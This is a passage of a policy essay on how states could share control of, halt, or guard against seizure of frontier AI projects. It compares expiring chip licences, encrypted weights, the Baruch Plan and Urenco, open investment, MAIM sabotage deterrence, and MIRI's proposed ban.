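| FlexHEG rules that last three months and need five signatures to extend | Five founders | Within three months | Locked chips and encrypted weights |

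The three-month delay could let the host get most of what it wanted. If the current rules allowed the run, the American half of the chips could take it from about half finished to about nine-tenths finished in that time. With three-day licences, those chips would add little more than 1% of the run.

The worst loss would be weights that the United States, as host, could read, because it has so much of the world's AI compute that it could run a stolen model on chips outside the project. If it had only encrypted weights, it would have to train a new model, using whatever its own researchers had learned on the project. Even then, training could take months, and the other founders would have their half of the chips and, with six shares, the model.

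The eight partners could continue only if the host, the United States, could not lock them out in turn. If all nine founders had to renew every licence, any of them could stop a dangerous run, but the United States could also seize control and shut down the chips in Britain and Japan by refusing its signature. Requiring only six signatures avoids this, because the eight partners can renew their licences without the host.

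The emergency might also be genuine. A rival could have attacked the datacentres, or the model could have begun to behave dangerously, and the partners might not know for several days whether the president was telling the truth. An undecided government leaves the host running if it holds a kill switch, whereas under a licence system its indecision stops the chips, so the president has to persuade five other governments to sign. Licences therefore protect better against seizure, but Washington might refuse them because a president at war would need foreign signatures to use computers at home.

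Aarne and Petrie describe a possible compromise, which they call a baseline ruleset. Chips whose permission had expired would be limited to a short list of permitted uses instead of shutting down completely. The host could keep using existing models for defence or hospitals but could not train new ones on the chips. The partners would have to decide in advance which models would be safe to leave with a host that seized the chips, and early versions of the hardware probably could not support the arrangement at all.

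## Siting, ownership and law as guards against the host state

Chips that reliably lock out a hostile owner are years away. Until then, the members of a joint project would have to rely on where they put the machines, who owns them, and what the host state would lose by breaking its promises. Governments faced a similar problem in 1946, when they discussed putting the most dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership.

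### Spreading dangerous plants among countries

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came from a US government committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of technical advisers under David Lilienthal. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main author. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could do safer work themselves, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

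The host country's army could seize any plant the Authority built there. The advisers accepted this, and thought a UN guard could be "little more than a token". They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, following a plan in the Authority's charter. If one country seized the plants on its territory, its rivals need not be at a disadvantage, because they would have similar plants on theirs.

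The plants would therefore be allocated among countries on strategic grounds, though each country could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, hold its material in forms unsuitable for bombs. The advisers estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war. Everyone would notice the seizure, so the other countries would have that time to prepare.

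This argument depends on both the delay and the equal plants, and with AI there might be almost no delay. A host that seized a datacentre containing readable weights could start using the model the same day. Its partners would need their own copy of the model, and enough chips to run it, before the seizure. Encrypting the weights would restore some of the delay.

Spreading the plants would also make them harder to stop. If the Authority ordered all of them to close, each host could keep its own open, and a host that suspected its rivals of doing so would have a reason to do the same. The advisers did see one advantage in giving the Authority a monopoly, which is that inspectors can detect an activity forbidden to everyone else much more easily than they can tell whether a permitted activity has an improper purpose. By the same logic, the members of an AI project could easily check a complete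 shutdown. A pause in training alone would be harder to check, because a datacentre running finished models still uses a lot of power and looks much like one training new models from outside.

The balance would take years to build, and until then the dangerous plants would stay in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down early, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Other countries would have the least protection at the start, when they had the least reason to trust the arrangement. An AI project would repeat this mistake if it opened its American datacentres first and trained a frontier model there while the foreign ones were still under construction. The members could avoid this by agreeing not to start a frontier run until the foreign sites had their chips.

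### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, Baruch kept the idea of spreading the plants but added punishments that the agreement would set in advance. Seizing one of the Authority's plants or wilfully interfering with the Authority's work would be an offence. He warned that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of a seizure, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

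The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto penalties. Baruch wanted this veto removed for violations of the atomic agreement, because otherwise a permanent member such as the United States or the Soviet Union could seize a plant and then block its own punishment.

Intelsat for AGI would let the United States vote on its own case, which is the flaw Baruch wanted to remove. If members were barred from voting on their own cases, the others would hold at most 48 percent of the total vote, and 32 percent would be enough for a two-thirds majority. This rule would also help enforce halts, since a host that ignored a valid order to stop could not vote down the penalty. The other members would still need a penalty that could deter a superpower.

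The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It believed the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, and didn't want Western inspectors on its territory, as Summerscales explains. The two countries also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted to ban bombs first, destroy all of them within three months, and set up controls afterwards. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

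Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Oppenheimer called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes for international control could win broad support at the time.

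The talks failed before any country could test whether spreading the plants would deter a seizure. The quarrel over who should move first could easily recur with AI. If a project's smaller members had to stop their own frontier training immediately, while the datacentres they had been promised were still three years away, they would be in much the same position that the Soviet Union refused to accept.

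### Urenco and the three-government veto

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations, is a working example of shared control over a dangerous technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created the arrangement in 1970 with the Treaty of Almelo. The treaty text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), sets up a Joint Committee in which each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous.

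Any one of the three governments can therefore block the siting of a major new plant, the export of equipment, the transfer of technology abroad or a change in ownership. When the owners were considering selling Urenco shares in 2013, they needed the consent of all three governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

To stop a plant that is already running, the committee must issue a directive, which the company has to obey but which also needs all three votes. If Germany and Britain wanted to shut a Dutch plant and the Netherlands disagreed, the committee could not order it to close. An AI project that copied this rule would give every member a veto over new datacentres and the host a veto over halting existing ones. Operating permits that expire, as the chip licences do, would fix this.

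The three founders share their research and must keep it secret from everyone else. They have been more careful with later hosts. According to Urenco, before it built a plant in the United States, the three governments signed a treaty with the US government in 1992 that applied the Almelo conditions there too. A later treaty, published by the UK government, covers a joint venture between Urenco and the French company Areva that develops enrichment centrifuges. The American and French plants use these centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", which the operators can run without learning how to build them.

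If the United States seized the plant, it would get working machines but not the knowledge to make more. Encrypted weights would give an AI project much the same protection. But unlike a centrifuge, which cannot help design a better centrifuge, a sealed model might be used for AI research by a host that could run it without reading the weights.

The secrecy rules did not prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Every additional site and supplier creates another opportunity for theft, which is an argument against spreading an AI project widely, even if spreading it would make seizure less attractive.

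Urenco's record is weak evidence of whether a treaty would stop a determined host, because its founders were allies, Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty forbids the company to make weapons-grade uranium. The treaty also lets a government block arbitration of a dispute by objecting on security grounds, and a host that had just seized a plant would very probably do so. CERN's host states kept a similar exception for their own security.

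After the first ten years, any government can leave Urenco's treaty with one year's notice. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues that threatening to leave became a way to force decisions, because one departure was widely expected to end the whole agreement. The treaty leaves the consequences of a departure to negotiation, although the rules on secrecy and safeguards continue in the meantime. In an AI project, a host that gave notice would negotiate while already holding the machines. The founders would need to agree at the outset that before leaving, a host must, for example, let its partners delete the weights.

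### Half the chips in the United States

Forethought's plan borrows the form of the 1946 idea by placing half of the compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. But MacAskill put half in the United States mainly to make the project attractive to the US government. He adds that electricity is generally cheaper there than in other likely founding countries and that its supply would be easier to expand. The Atomic Development Authority would have put strategic balance ahead of such considerations.

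Even if the project's chips were split equally between the United States and its partners, the United States would have more computing power overall, because most of the world's AI compute is already American. Suppose the project owned 60% of the world's AI compute, an enormous share, and divided it equally, while three-quarters of the compute outside the project remained American. The United States would still have 60% of the world's total. After a seizure, its former partners could keep working, but they would be further behind than an equal split suggests.

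The draft treaty also allows a single country to host the entire foreign half of the compute, since its wording is "country or countries". If Canada hosted all of it, the other seven foreign founders would have no machines on their own territory and would depend on Canada if the United States defected. An order to halt would then need the cooperation of two hosts. Spreading the foreign half among all eight would give each about 6% of the project's compute, and an order to halt would need the cooperation of nine hosts. A host with 6% could hardly finish a frontier training run alone, but it could keep using an existing model if it had the weights.

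Ownership adds limited protection. Under the draft, the international organisation owns the models and other intellectual property, so an American seizure would take something that legally belonged to the partners as well. But the draft doesn't specify a court where the organisation could assert its rights, or who owns the buildings. The members could also vote, as a major decision, to transfer the rights to a private company. If that company were American, the partners could no longer claim that the host had taken their property.

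### Copies of the weights in every member state

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes putting all the training clusters in the United States but allowing finished models to leave. The project would be a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and private companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the US government gets the most advanced capabilities first.

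The US government would make the final decisions in this partnership. Belfield thinks it would reject any voting system in which it might be outvoted, so the allies would have the right to be informed and consulted, and could leave if they objected strongly. American agencies would handle security for the clusters. He considers spreading the clusters among several countries, but expects this would cost more, slow training, weaken security and make it harder to rule out a secret training run.

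Washington could therefore halt the project by itself, but an ally could not. An ally that left would have little effect on a run already under way, though it might slow the next one if it was important to the chip supply. Belfield suggests that the allies could threaten to build a rival project together, but questions how convincing the threat would be while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

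The host state's allies would at least know more than outsiders, because the project would have to tell its members when a training run was due to start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. The members would also decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster, and an ally worried about safety could then refuse to contribute.

The allies have some historical reason to worry about such terms. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. As Belfield notes, they had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. The British thought they had been promised continued cooperation under a 1944 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. In April 1946 Truman told them that the United States would share only basic science, and that summer Congress passed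 a law making wider cooperation illegal. The host could exclude its partners without using force because it already had the plants and could change its own law.

Belfield offers two ways to share an AI model after training. In one, users in the member countries send their requests to a central service run by the partnership. The central service is more secure, but the United States could cut off every ally at once. In the other, the partnership sends the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which can adapt the model and offer it to local users. The partnership would also sell or transfer its older chips to these companies and agencies when it bought new ones.

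Under the second option, if the United States took over the project, the allies would still have the last model that the partnership sent them, and perhaps enough chips to run it. Only Washington would have the newest clusters and any model it had not yet shared. The allies might manage well enough with the older model if each generation were only slightly better than the last, but if AI research had begun to speed up sharply, a model six months old might be a poor substitute for the newest one.

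Sending out copies of a model makes it harder to withdraw. Suppose ten countries each license two bodies to hold the weights, and the partnership then finds that the model can help untrained people make biological weapons. It asks all 20 bodies to stop using the model and delete it. If each has a 98% chance of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is only about 67%. The partnership would also have to worry about any copies that had already leaked.

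Belfield compares the licensed bodies to power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant. Inspectors would watch the licensed bodies for illicit copying and for training that gave the model dangerous abilities. The comparison makes the inspectors' task sound easier than it is. An inspector can weigh the fuel a power station has left, but a model has no remainder to measure, because neither using it nor stealing a copy of its weights depletes the original.

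These arrangements affect training and use differently:

| Arrangement | What an American takeover would gain | Who must cooperate to stop training | Who must cooperate to stop using a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, with the weights at every site | Half of the project's chips and a model that the partners also have | Every host with a run on its territory | Every host |
| Belfield's partnership, with a central service | All the training chips and every model | The United States | The United States |
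| Belfield's partnership, with licensed copies | All the training chips and any unshared models | The United States | Every country with a copy |

Licensed copies are clearly better than the central service if the partners most fear losing access to AI, but the central service is better if they most fear that the project will release a dangerous model and they trust Washington to switch it off. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new model for several months before distributing it. The allies would be a little behind, but the project could still withdraw the model while it was most likely to discover a serious problem.

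### Shareholders as a deterrent

Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would protect an AGI company by giving many people abroad a financial stake in it. Investors everywhere could buy shares, and governments could do so through pension funds or sovereign wealth funds. If the host state took over the company, it would take property from all of them. For example, if foreigners owned 40% of a company worth $5 trillion, the host would face claims of about $2 trillion and anger from many governments.

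Existing practice suggests that this could work as a deterrent. Belfield thinks the United States is very unlikely to nationalise its AI companies. It would have to pay their market price, which could run to trillions of dollars, or take them without full payment and face strong legal and political opposition. The technology sector also makes up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so action against AI companies would hurt many American savers.

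American courts have reversed a government seizure before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back. A court could also order the government to return an AI company, but by then officials might have copied the model weights, and nobody could be sure that they had deleted every copy.

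International law is slower. Many investment treaties let foreign shareholders bring a claim against the host before an international tribunal, which can order compensation. In 2014 such a tribunal awarded about $50 billion to the former majority owners of Yukos, a Russian oil company, and Russia refused to pay. The United States has no treaty allowing such claims with Britain, Germany, Japan or China, so investors from those countries who wanted this protection would need new agreements before buying shares in an American AGI company.

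Financial losses also deter a government less when it has a great deal to gain from a takeover. A government that expected AGI to bring it lasting military superiority might accept $2 trillion in claims and a stock market crash. Wide shareholding would therefore work best in the years before AGI, when a takeover would bring moderate gains and immediate losses. It would offer much less protection when the temptation to seize the project is greatest, a period the other plans also worry about.

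### Who could halt a company with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom describes his model as having something like a dual veto, because a project would need the support of both the company and the host government. Either could stop a training run. This improves on a purely national project, where the government decides alone, but it gives foreign governments no veto, even if their citizens own much of the company.

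Shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the managers, but shareholders usually cannot directly order the company to stop a particular training run. Founders of technology companies also often keep shares with extra votes. If founders owned 10% of the shares with ten votes each, and all other shares had one vote each, the founders would have about 53% of the votes. Investors from a hundred countries could own the other 90% of the shares and still not have enough votes to replace a director.

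Wide ownership might even make a halt less likely. A long pause would lower the share price, and the losses would fall on pension funds in the foreign countries that might otherwise press for caution. A government whose citizens had invested $50 billion in the company would have a financial reason to hope that an alarming test result was wrong.

The main objection to the model is fairness. Critics say it would legitimise an enormous windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, some of whom, in the critics' view, made the world more dangerous by starting a race. Bostrom replies that governments should be reluctant to confiscate wealth from people who invested under the existing rules, but could still tax it. He suggests, as one possibility, an additional 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. He accepts that a tax approaching 100% would be confiscation and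 would defeat the model's purpose.

This is a fair reply to the demand for confiscation, though it won't satisfy people who think the founders deserve no reward. Some critics also worry that new investment would speed up AI development. Governments could largely avoid this by buying existing shares from other investors, because the company receives no money from those sales.

But if a very high tax can amount to confiscation, as the reply holds, so can an order that stops a company's main business for years. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, brought a claim before an international tribunal. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay it about €1.4 billion. If the host ordered a long pause, an AGI company's shareholders could make a similar claim, perhaps one hundreds of times larger, so the legal protection that discourages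 a takeover would also discourage a halt.

The host could set the terms for compensation before anyone bought shares. Investors would accept that they had no right to compensation if the government stopped a training run or withdrew a model for safety reasons. They would keep that right if the government, or a company acting for it, used the model or continued the training itself. The government could then order a safety halt without paying investors, but only if it also gave up using the model.

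## Halting power held by governments outside the project

Votes, keys and shares are ways to halt development from inside a project, but a host that takes over the datacentre may be able to ignore them. Governments can also stop training from outside, for example by launching a cyberattack on the datacentre. Some strategists expect them to do so even if no treaty allows it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

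In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) named this prospect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

The theory concerns superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. A state that controlled such a system might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Either way, its rivals would have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. They would probably start with spying and cyberattacks, then try to cut off the supply of chips, and as a last resort fire missiles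 at the datacentre or its power plant. A government that expected this would have less reason to race.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states mainly threaten to make a rival's AI project fail, rather than to punish the rival afterward as in nuclear deterrence, so the strategy depends on sabotage working. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, recommends that states keep the situation stable by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, building their datacentres far from cities, and letting rivals see what is happening inside.

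A joint project would face these threats too. China or Russia might well see Intelsat for AGI, with its American majority, as a bid for dominance, and sabotage it. The project's own members could also threaten the host, but most of them could not do much damage to a datacentre on American soil. The governments best able to use force to stop an American seizure would therefore mostly be outside the project, with no particular reason to protect New Zealand's interests in it.

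### Whether the threat would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, agrees that states are unlikely to do nothing while a rival builds it. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the threat of sabotage would probably not produce effective or stable deterrence.

One difficulty is that nobody has drawn a clear line that a rival must not cross, and outsiders might not see a rival cross it. Suppose China warns the United States not to let AI take over AI research. It would be unclear whether a laboratory had crossed that line if AI systems wrote the code and ran the experiments while people chose which experiments to run. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* adds that governments will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which gives them a reason to strike early.

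MIRI also questions whether sabotage could keep a rival from reaching its goal. A missile can destroy a building full of chips, but the developer may have a saved copy of the model elsewhere and other chips to train it on. A state that expects an attack to delay it by three months might accept the risk and continue.

The third problem is that the decision to strike could change very quickly. Suppose a government thinks a war would be a fifth as bad as permanent domination by its rival, and that bombing the rival's datacentre would certainly start the war and stop the project. Striking is then the better choice if the government thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If the bombing has only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the threshold rises to 40%. A single intelligence report could move the government's estimate past either threshold, and its rival would not know what the threshold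 was.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. Governments would then have to choose between stabilising these threats and leaving them to develop chaotically. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that states will refrain from threats, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter anybody, which is MIRI's main doubt.

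Defenders of deterrence also argue that unclear red lines can be useful. A government that announces an exact threshold has to respond automatically when a rival crosses it or lose credibility. A vaguer warning lets the government fit its response to the circumstances, and may make rivals more careful. Governments may also know more about rival projects than critics fear, because the leading laboratories employ engineers from many countries who could pass on information. These engineers would become less useful as sources as AI replaced them, which is also when rivals would most want the information.

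Even if deterrence works, sabotage is a crude way to halt a project. It could stop a host from continuing alone, but it couldn't give members a three-week pause to investigate a strange test result.

### An off-switch for a minority of states

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, tries to turn this threat into an orderly procedure. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few monitored sites and supervise the training of new models there. Nobody else could do AI research above an agreed amount of compute. The sites would also hold much of the compute for running finished models, which member states would use for approved purposes. This goes further than MAGIC, which would mainly restrict training.

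The strategy's model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries created in 1951. Its executive, the High Authority, could act without waiting for every government, but a council of ministers could constrain it on important matters. The community's institutions were working 27 months after France proposed it, and the strategy cites this as evidence that governments can pool a vital industry quickly.

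The organisation could punish members that broke the rules by cutting off their access to its most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute in general. Member states could also stop AI development themselves, either by voting to pause progress against the organisation's wishes or by shutting down the chips remotely. A minority of members would be enough for either. The suggested threshold for a remote shutdown is about 30% of members, though it could be higher than 50%.

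The low threshold is meant to stop any coalition from protecting a dangerous project by voting against a shutdown or failing to act. It makes this much harder, but not impossible. In an organisation of 50 members, 15 could use the switch, so a project's supporters would need 36 governments to keep it running. If a shutdown took a majority of 26, they would need only 25. The low threshold would also give small countries real influence, which they lack under Intelsat for AGI.

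### How a minority might misuse it

The author thinks a 30% threshold is high enough to prevent abuse by one state or a few. It does protect well against isolated mistakes. If each of 50 governments had a one in ten chance of wrongly wanting a shutdown, and they decided independently, the chance of 15 or more (30%) wanting one would be less than 1 in 10,000.

However, governments often act in blocs. The European Union's 27 members would be a majority of a 50-member organisation and could stop the chips without any other member's support. If every member of the United Nations joined, 58 countries could stop them, and the 58 smallest have less than 1% of the world's population. A great power might find it fairly easy to win over that many small states with aid or threats.

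The minority might also want a shutdown for reasons other than safety. The organisation would allocate compute through quotas that took account of population and need, so fifteen governments could threaten a shutdown to get larger quotas. A state with a secret project could join them to catch up while everyone else's chips were off. The strategy's author warns that long pauses increase the relative power of states that cheat.

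If votes were weighted by each country's share of the world's AI compute, the United States, with about 75%, could shut everything down by itself, and the other members, with 25% combined, could never use the switch without it. The strategy avoids this by counting member states instead, but that allows blocs of small countries to use the switch.

The proposal also doesn't explain how a shutdown would end. If the same 15 governments could use the switch again as soon as the chips restarted, the project could run only while at least 36 members accepted it. A better rule might let 30% of members stop the chips for two weeks, but require half to extend the shutdown to three months and two-thirds to extend it further. The organisation's penalties would already work similarly, with heavier ones needing more votes. A temporary shutdown would give the minority time to present its evidence without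 letting it block the project for years.

The switch would need to be a licence that expires, as in a joint project, to work against an unwilling host. Each renewal would need 36 signatures so that any 15 of 50 members could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If each government had an 80% chance of signing in time, about 6% of renewals would fail by accident. Renewing every three days would therefore lead to roughly seven unintended shutdowns a year. Automatic signatures would prevent most of these shutdowns, but a government that had become undecided would then have to remember to cancel its signature.

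### Force as the last resort

If a host defeated the off-switch, the strategy would leave other states free to attack the datacentre. They would not need permission from the organisation or from one another, so they would keep this power even if somebody captured the organisation. Datacentres would be in remote areas to limit casualties.

The organisation would start with existing large training centres, many of which are in the United States, so the hardest case would be a strike on American soil. Few countries could carry out such a strike, and all of them would have to consider how the US government might respond. The author puts some hope in France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons and better relations with both AI superpowers than the superpowers have with each other. France would first try market restrictions, cyberattacks and other sabotage. It would fire missiles only if these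 failed and it judged that letting the work continue would be worse.

The author thinks the United States would probably not respond with nuclear weapons if France, an ally, bombed its most valuable datacentre, because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking nuclear retaliation and a nuclear attack on France would risk one in return. But Russia was already fighting a war it had started, and it had strong reasons not to widen it. An American president could also do France great harm without nuclear weapons. Both governments would know this, which makes a French threat to bomb the datacentre less believable. The author expects France to be reluctant to use this kind of pressure before AI has substantially automated AI research.

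The plan would also use deterrence to bring governments into the organisation. It draws on AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay arguing that states can use strategic pressure to overcome barriers to mutual benefit rather than to extract concessions. European governments would strengthen their nuclear forces and warn that developing advanced AI outside a cooperative framework threatens everyone, while also offering membership.

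The US or Chinese government might hear only a threat and ignore the offer. The author replies that the warning would be general, would not single out any country, and would come with a proposal that also served the other side's interests. A government might still see a warning of eventual missile strikes as a threat. The author concedes that pressure on foreign public opinion could backfire, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

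Small states gain more than other states from the off-switch but less from the right to use force. Against a determined superpower, the strategy would ultimately depend on a few nuclear-armed governments, much as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does.

### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's researchers have also drafted an alternative with no shared project to halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous training everywhere, possibly for decades. They argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so putting an international body in charge of building it would not solve the problem. The plan includes a globally monitored development project only near its end, as one possible condition for lifting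 the ban.

The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as MAGIC's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller runs do not. The draft also caps additional training of an older model at 10²³ operations, to keep developers from getting around the main limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Such research has been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, and would otherwise make the limits useless.

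An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. Any action would require both to agree. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would run the inspections and set the detailed rules, but either Council member could veto the Body's decisions. Other countries could join the coalition, raise complaints and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

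One government can therefore stop some things alone, but needs the other's agreement for others:

| Proposed step | Whose agreement it needs | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Allow an exception above 10²⁴ | The Director-General, with no veto from either | The ban stays |
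| Pause a run that both have approved | The technical body, with no veto from either | The run continues |
| Keep an emergency change to the limits after 30 days | Both | The old limits return |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both | Nobody inspects it |
| Disable chips remotely, if they have the necessary device | Both | The chips stay on |
| Declare a violation and call for sanctions | Both | The coalition takes no action |
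| Sabotage or attack a dangerous project | Neither | One government can act alone |

Each superpower has a strong right to prevent new training. China could refuse a medium-sized run in Texas, or anywhere else in the coalition, even if the United States did not accept its reasons. American inspectors could do the same in Shanghai. Training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal unless someone grants an exception, so neither government has to act to prevent it. If the two governments stopped cooperating altogether, no new frontier run could lawfully begin.

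Their right to enforce the ban is much weaker. If American intelligence found a secret datacentre in China, Beijing could block the inspection, the finding that it had broken the agreement, and the order to disable its chips. In 1946, Baruch wanted to take away this kind of veto over punishment. Scher and colleagues keep it because they doubt that either superpower would join without it. The Council would be far more effective against a third country, where the United States and China might well agree.

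In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately lower the training limit or the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, without waiting for the Council to agree. The change would last 30 days. It isn't entirely clear whether one superpower could use its general veto before then. The draft should specify whether it could, because a government racing to finish a prohibited run would try.

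To make up for the weak Council, the agreement explicitly allows force. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. It would normally have to try sanctions and similar measures first, but it wouldn't need a vote. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could block a finding against itself. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, though a nuclear power might not keep that promise after losing a datacentre.

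The agreement relies on the same kind of threat that MIRI criticises in MAIM, but it improves the conditions for making one. A numerical limit is much clearer than a ban on seeking dominance, and inspectors would be continuously present at declared sites, so both sides would probably notice an open violation early. Secret sites would still be harder to find, and each government would depend heavily on its own spies and on whistleblowers to detect them.

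Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, there would be no joint project to seize, but each country would still have chips on its own territory. Large datacentres could stay where they are, under private ownership. If the United States expelled the inspectors, a large cluster could pass the training limit within hours and finish a frontier run within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to do this if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They decided against dismantling because it would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work.

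A country that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The draft omits kill switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's clusters, though Scher and colleagues mention them in their notes as one stronger protection. Kill switches would let either government stop the other without firing a missile, but a false alarm could destroy most of a country's AI industry.

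The plan becomes harder to carry out as AI systems improve. Scher and colleagues thought that the systems of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have become far more capable since then. If finished models can do useful AI research, inspectors would need to know what every large datacentre was using them for, which Scher and colleagues admit might become impossible.

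### A promise to pause for one month

MacAskill proposes a much smaller commitment in a note that Forethought published. Only the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. Other countries could send delegates to a convention that month if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on problems that very fast progress might cause, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space.

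A panel of leading experts would decide when to declare an intelligence explosion, based on AI tests, investment figures and economic data. The panel would need to act before any country became far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that political leaders took the danger seriously. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion that never came. Progress might also stay gradual, and governments might neglect the growing dangers while they waited for the panel's declaration.

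The United States would lose little by pausing if it had a comfortable lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up if the Americans stopped. A one-month pause would use up a sixth of that lead, and extending it twice by a month would bring the total to half. Delegates to the convention would therefore be under pressure to finish quickly. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had agreed on much of the text the year before. MacAskill expects AI to help with the drafting, and thinks governments would do much of the work beforehand if they knew the convention was coming.

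The promise itself has nothing very solid behind it. The proposal offers several reasons for the United States to keep it:

- Other countries might otherwise steal the model, withhold essential equipment or attack the datacentres.
- American leaders might fear that an intelligence explosion would threaten their own positions.
- AI researchers could form a union and agree to stop work if the government broke its word.

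The first reason relies again on MAIM's threats, and the same doubts about whether they would work apply. The threats should be more credible at this stage than after the United States had pulled far ahead, which is why the timing of the threshold matters so much. A leader's fear of losing power is a less reliable protection, because it might lead one president to pause and another to accelerate in the hope of controlling the technology before a domestic opponent did.

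The researchers' union is the most interesting of the three, because its members could halt work inside the laboratories without military force. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies had already signed a statement on the need to be able to slow down, but giving up a job is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. The pause would also begin when AI was about to take over much of the researchers' work, so the union might lose its ability to stop a laboratory within two years.

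None of these arrangements gives another country the right to start the pause, extend it or decide what the convention adopts. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say on most matters because he doubts that a more generous plan would be politically feasible. The convention could agree to continue development through an international collaboration. The founders would then have a few weeks to negotiate their voting rules and kill switches with a partner that could resume work alone as soon as the month ended.

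Congress could make the promise harder to break by requiring a licence for every frontier training run, suspending all licences automatically when the panel signalled, and forbidding officials to renew them for 30 days. A president who wanted to continue would then have to persuade Congress to change the law or openly defy it. Foreign governments could add a penalty. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, could ban exports of chip-making machines to the United States if it broke the pause. A ban would hurt the American AI industry in later years, but it would not affect chips already installed, and the 30-day pause would end long before any factory ran short of machines.

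## Training that survives the loss of a site

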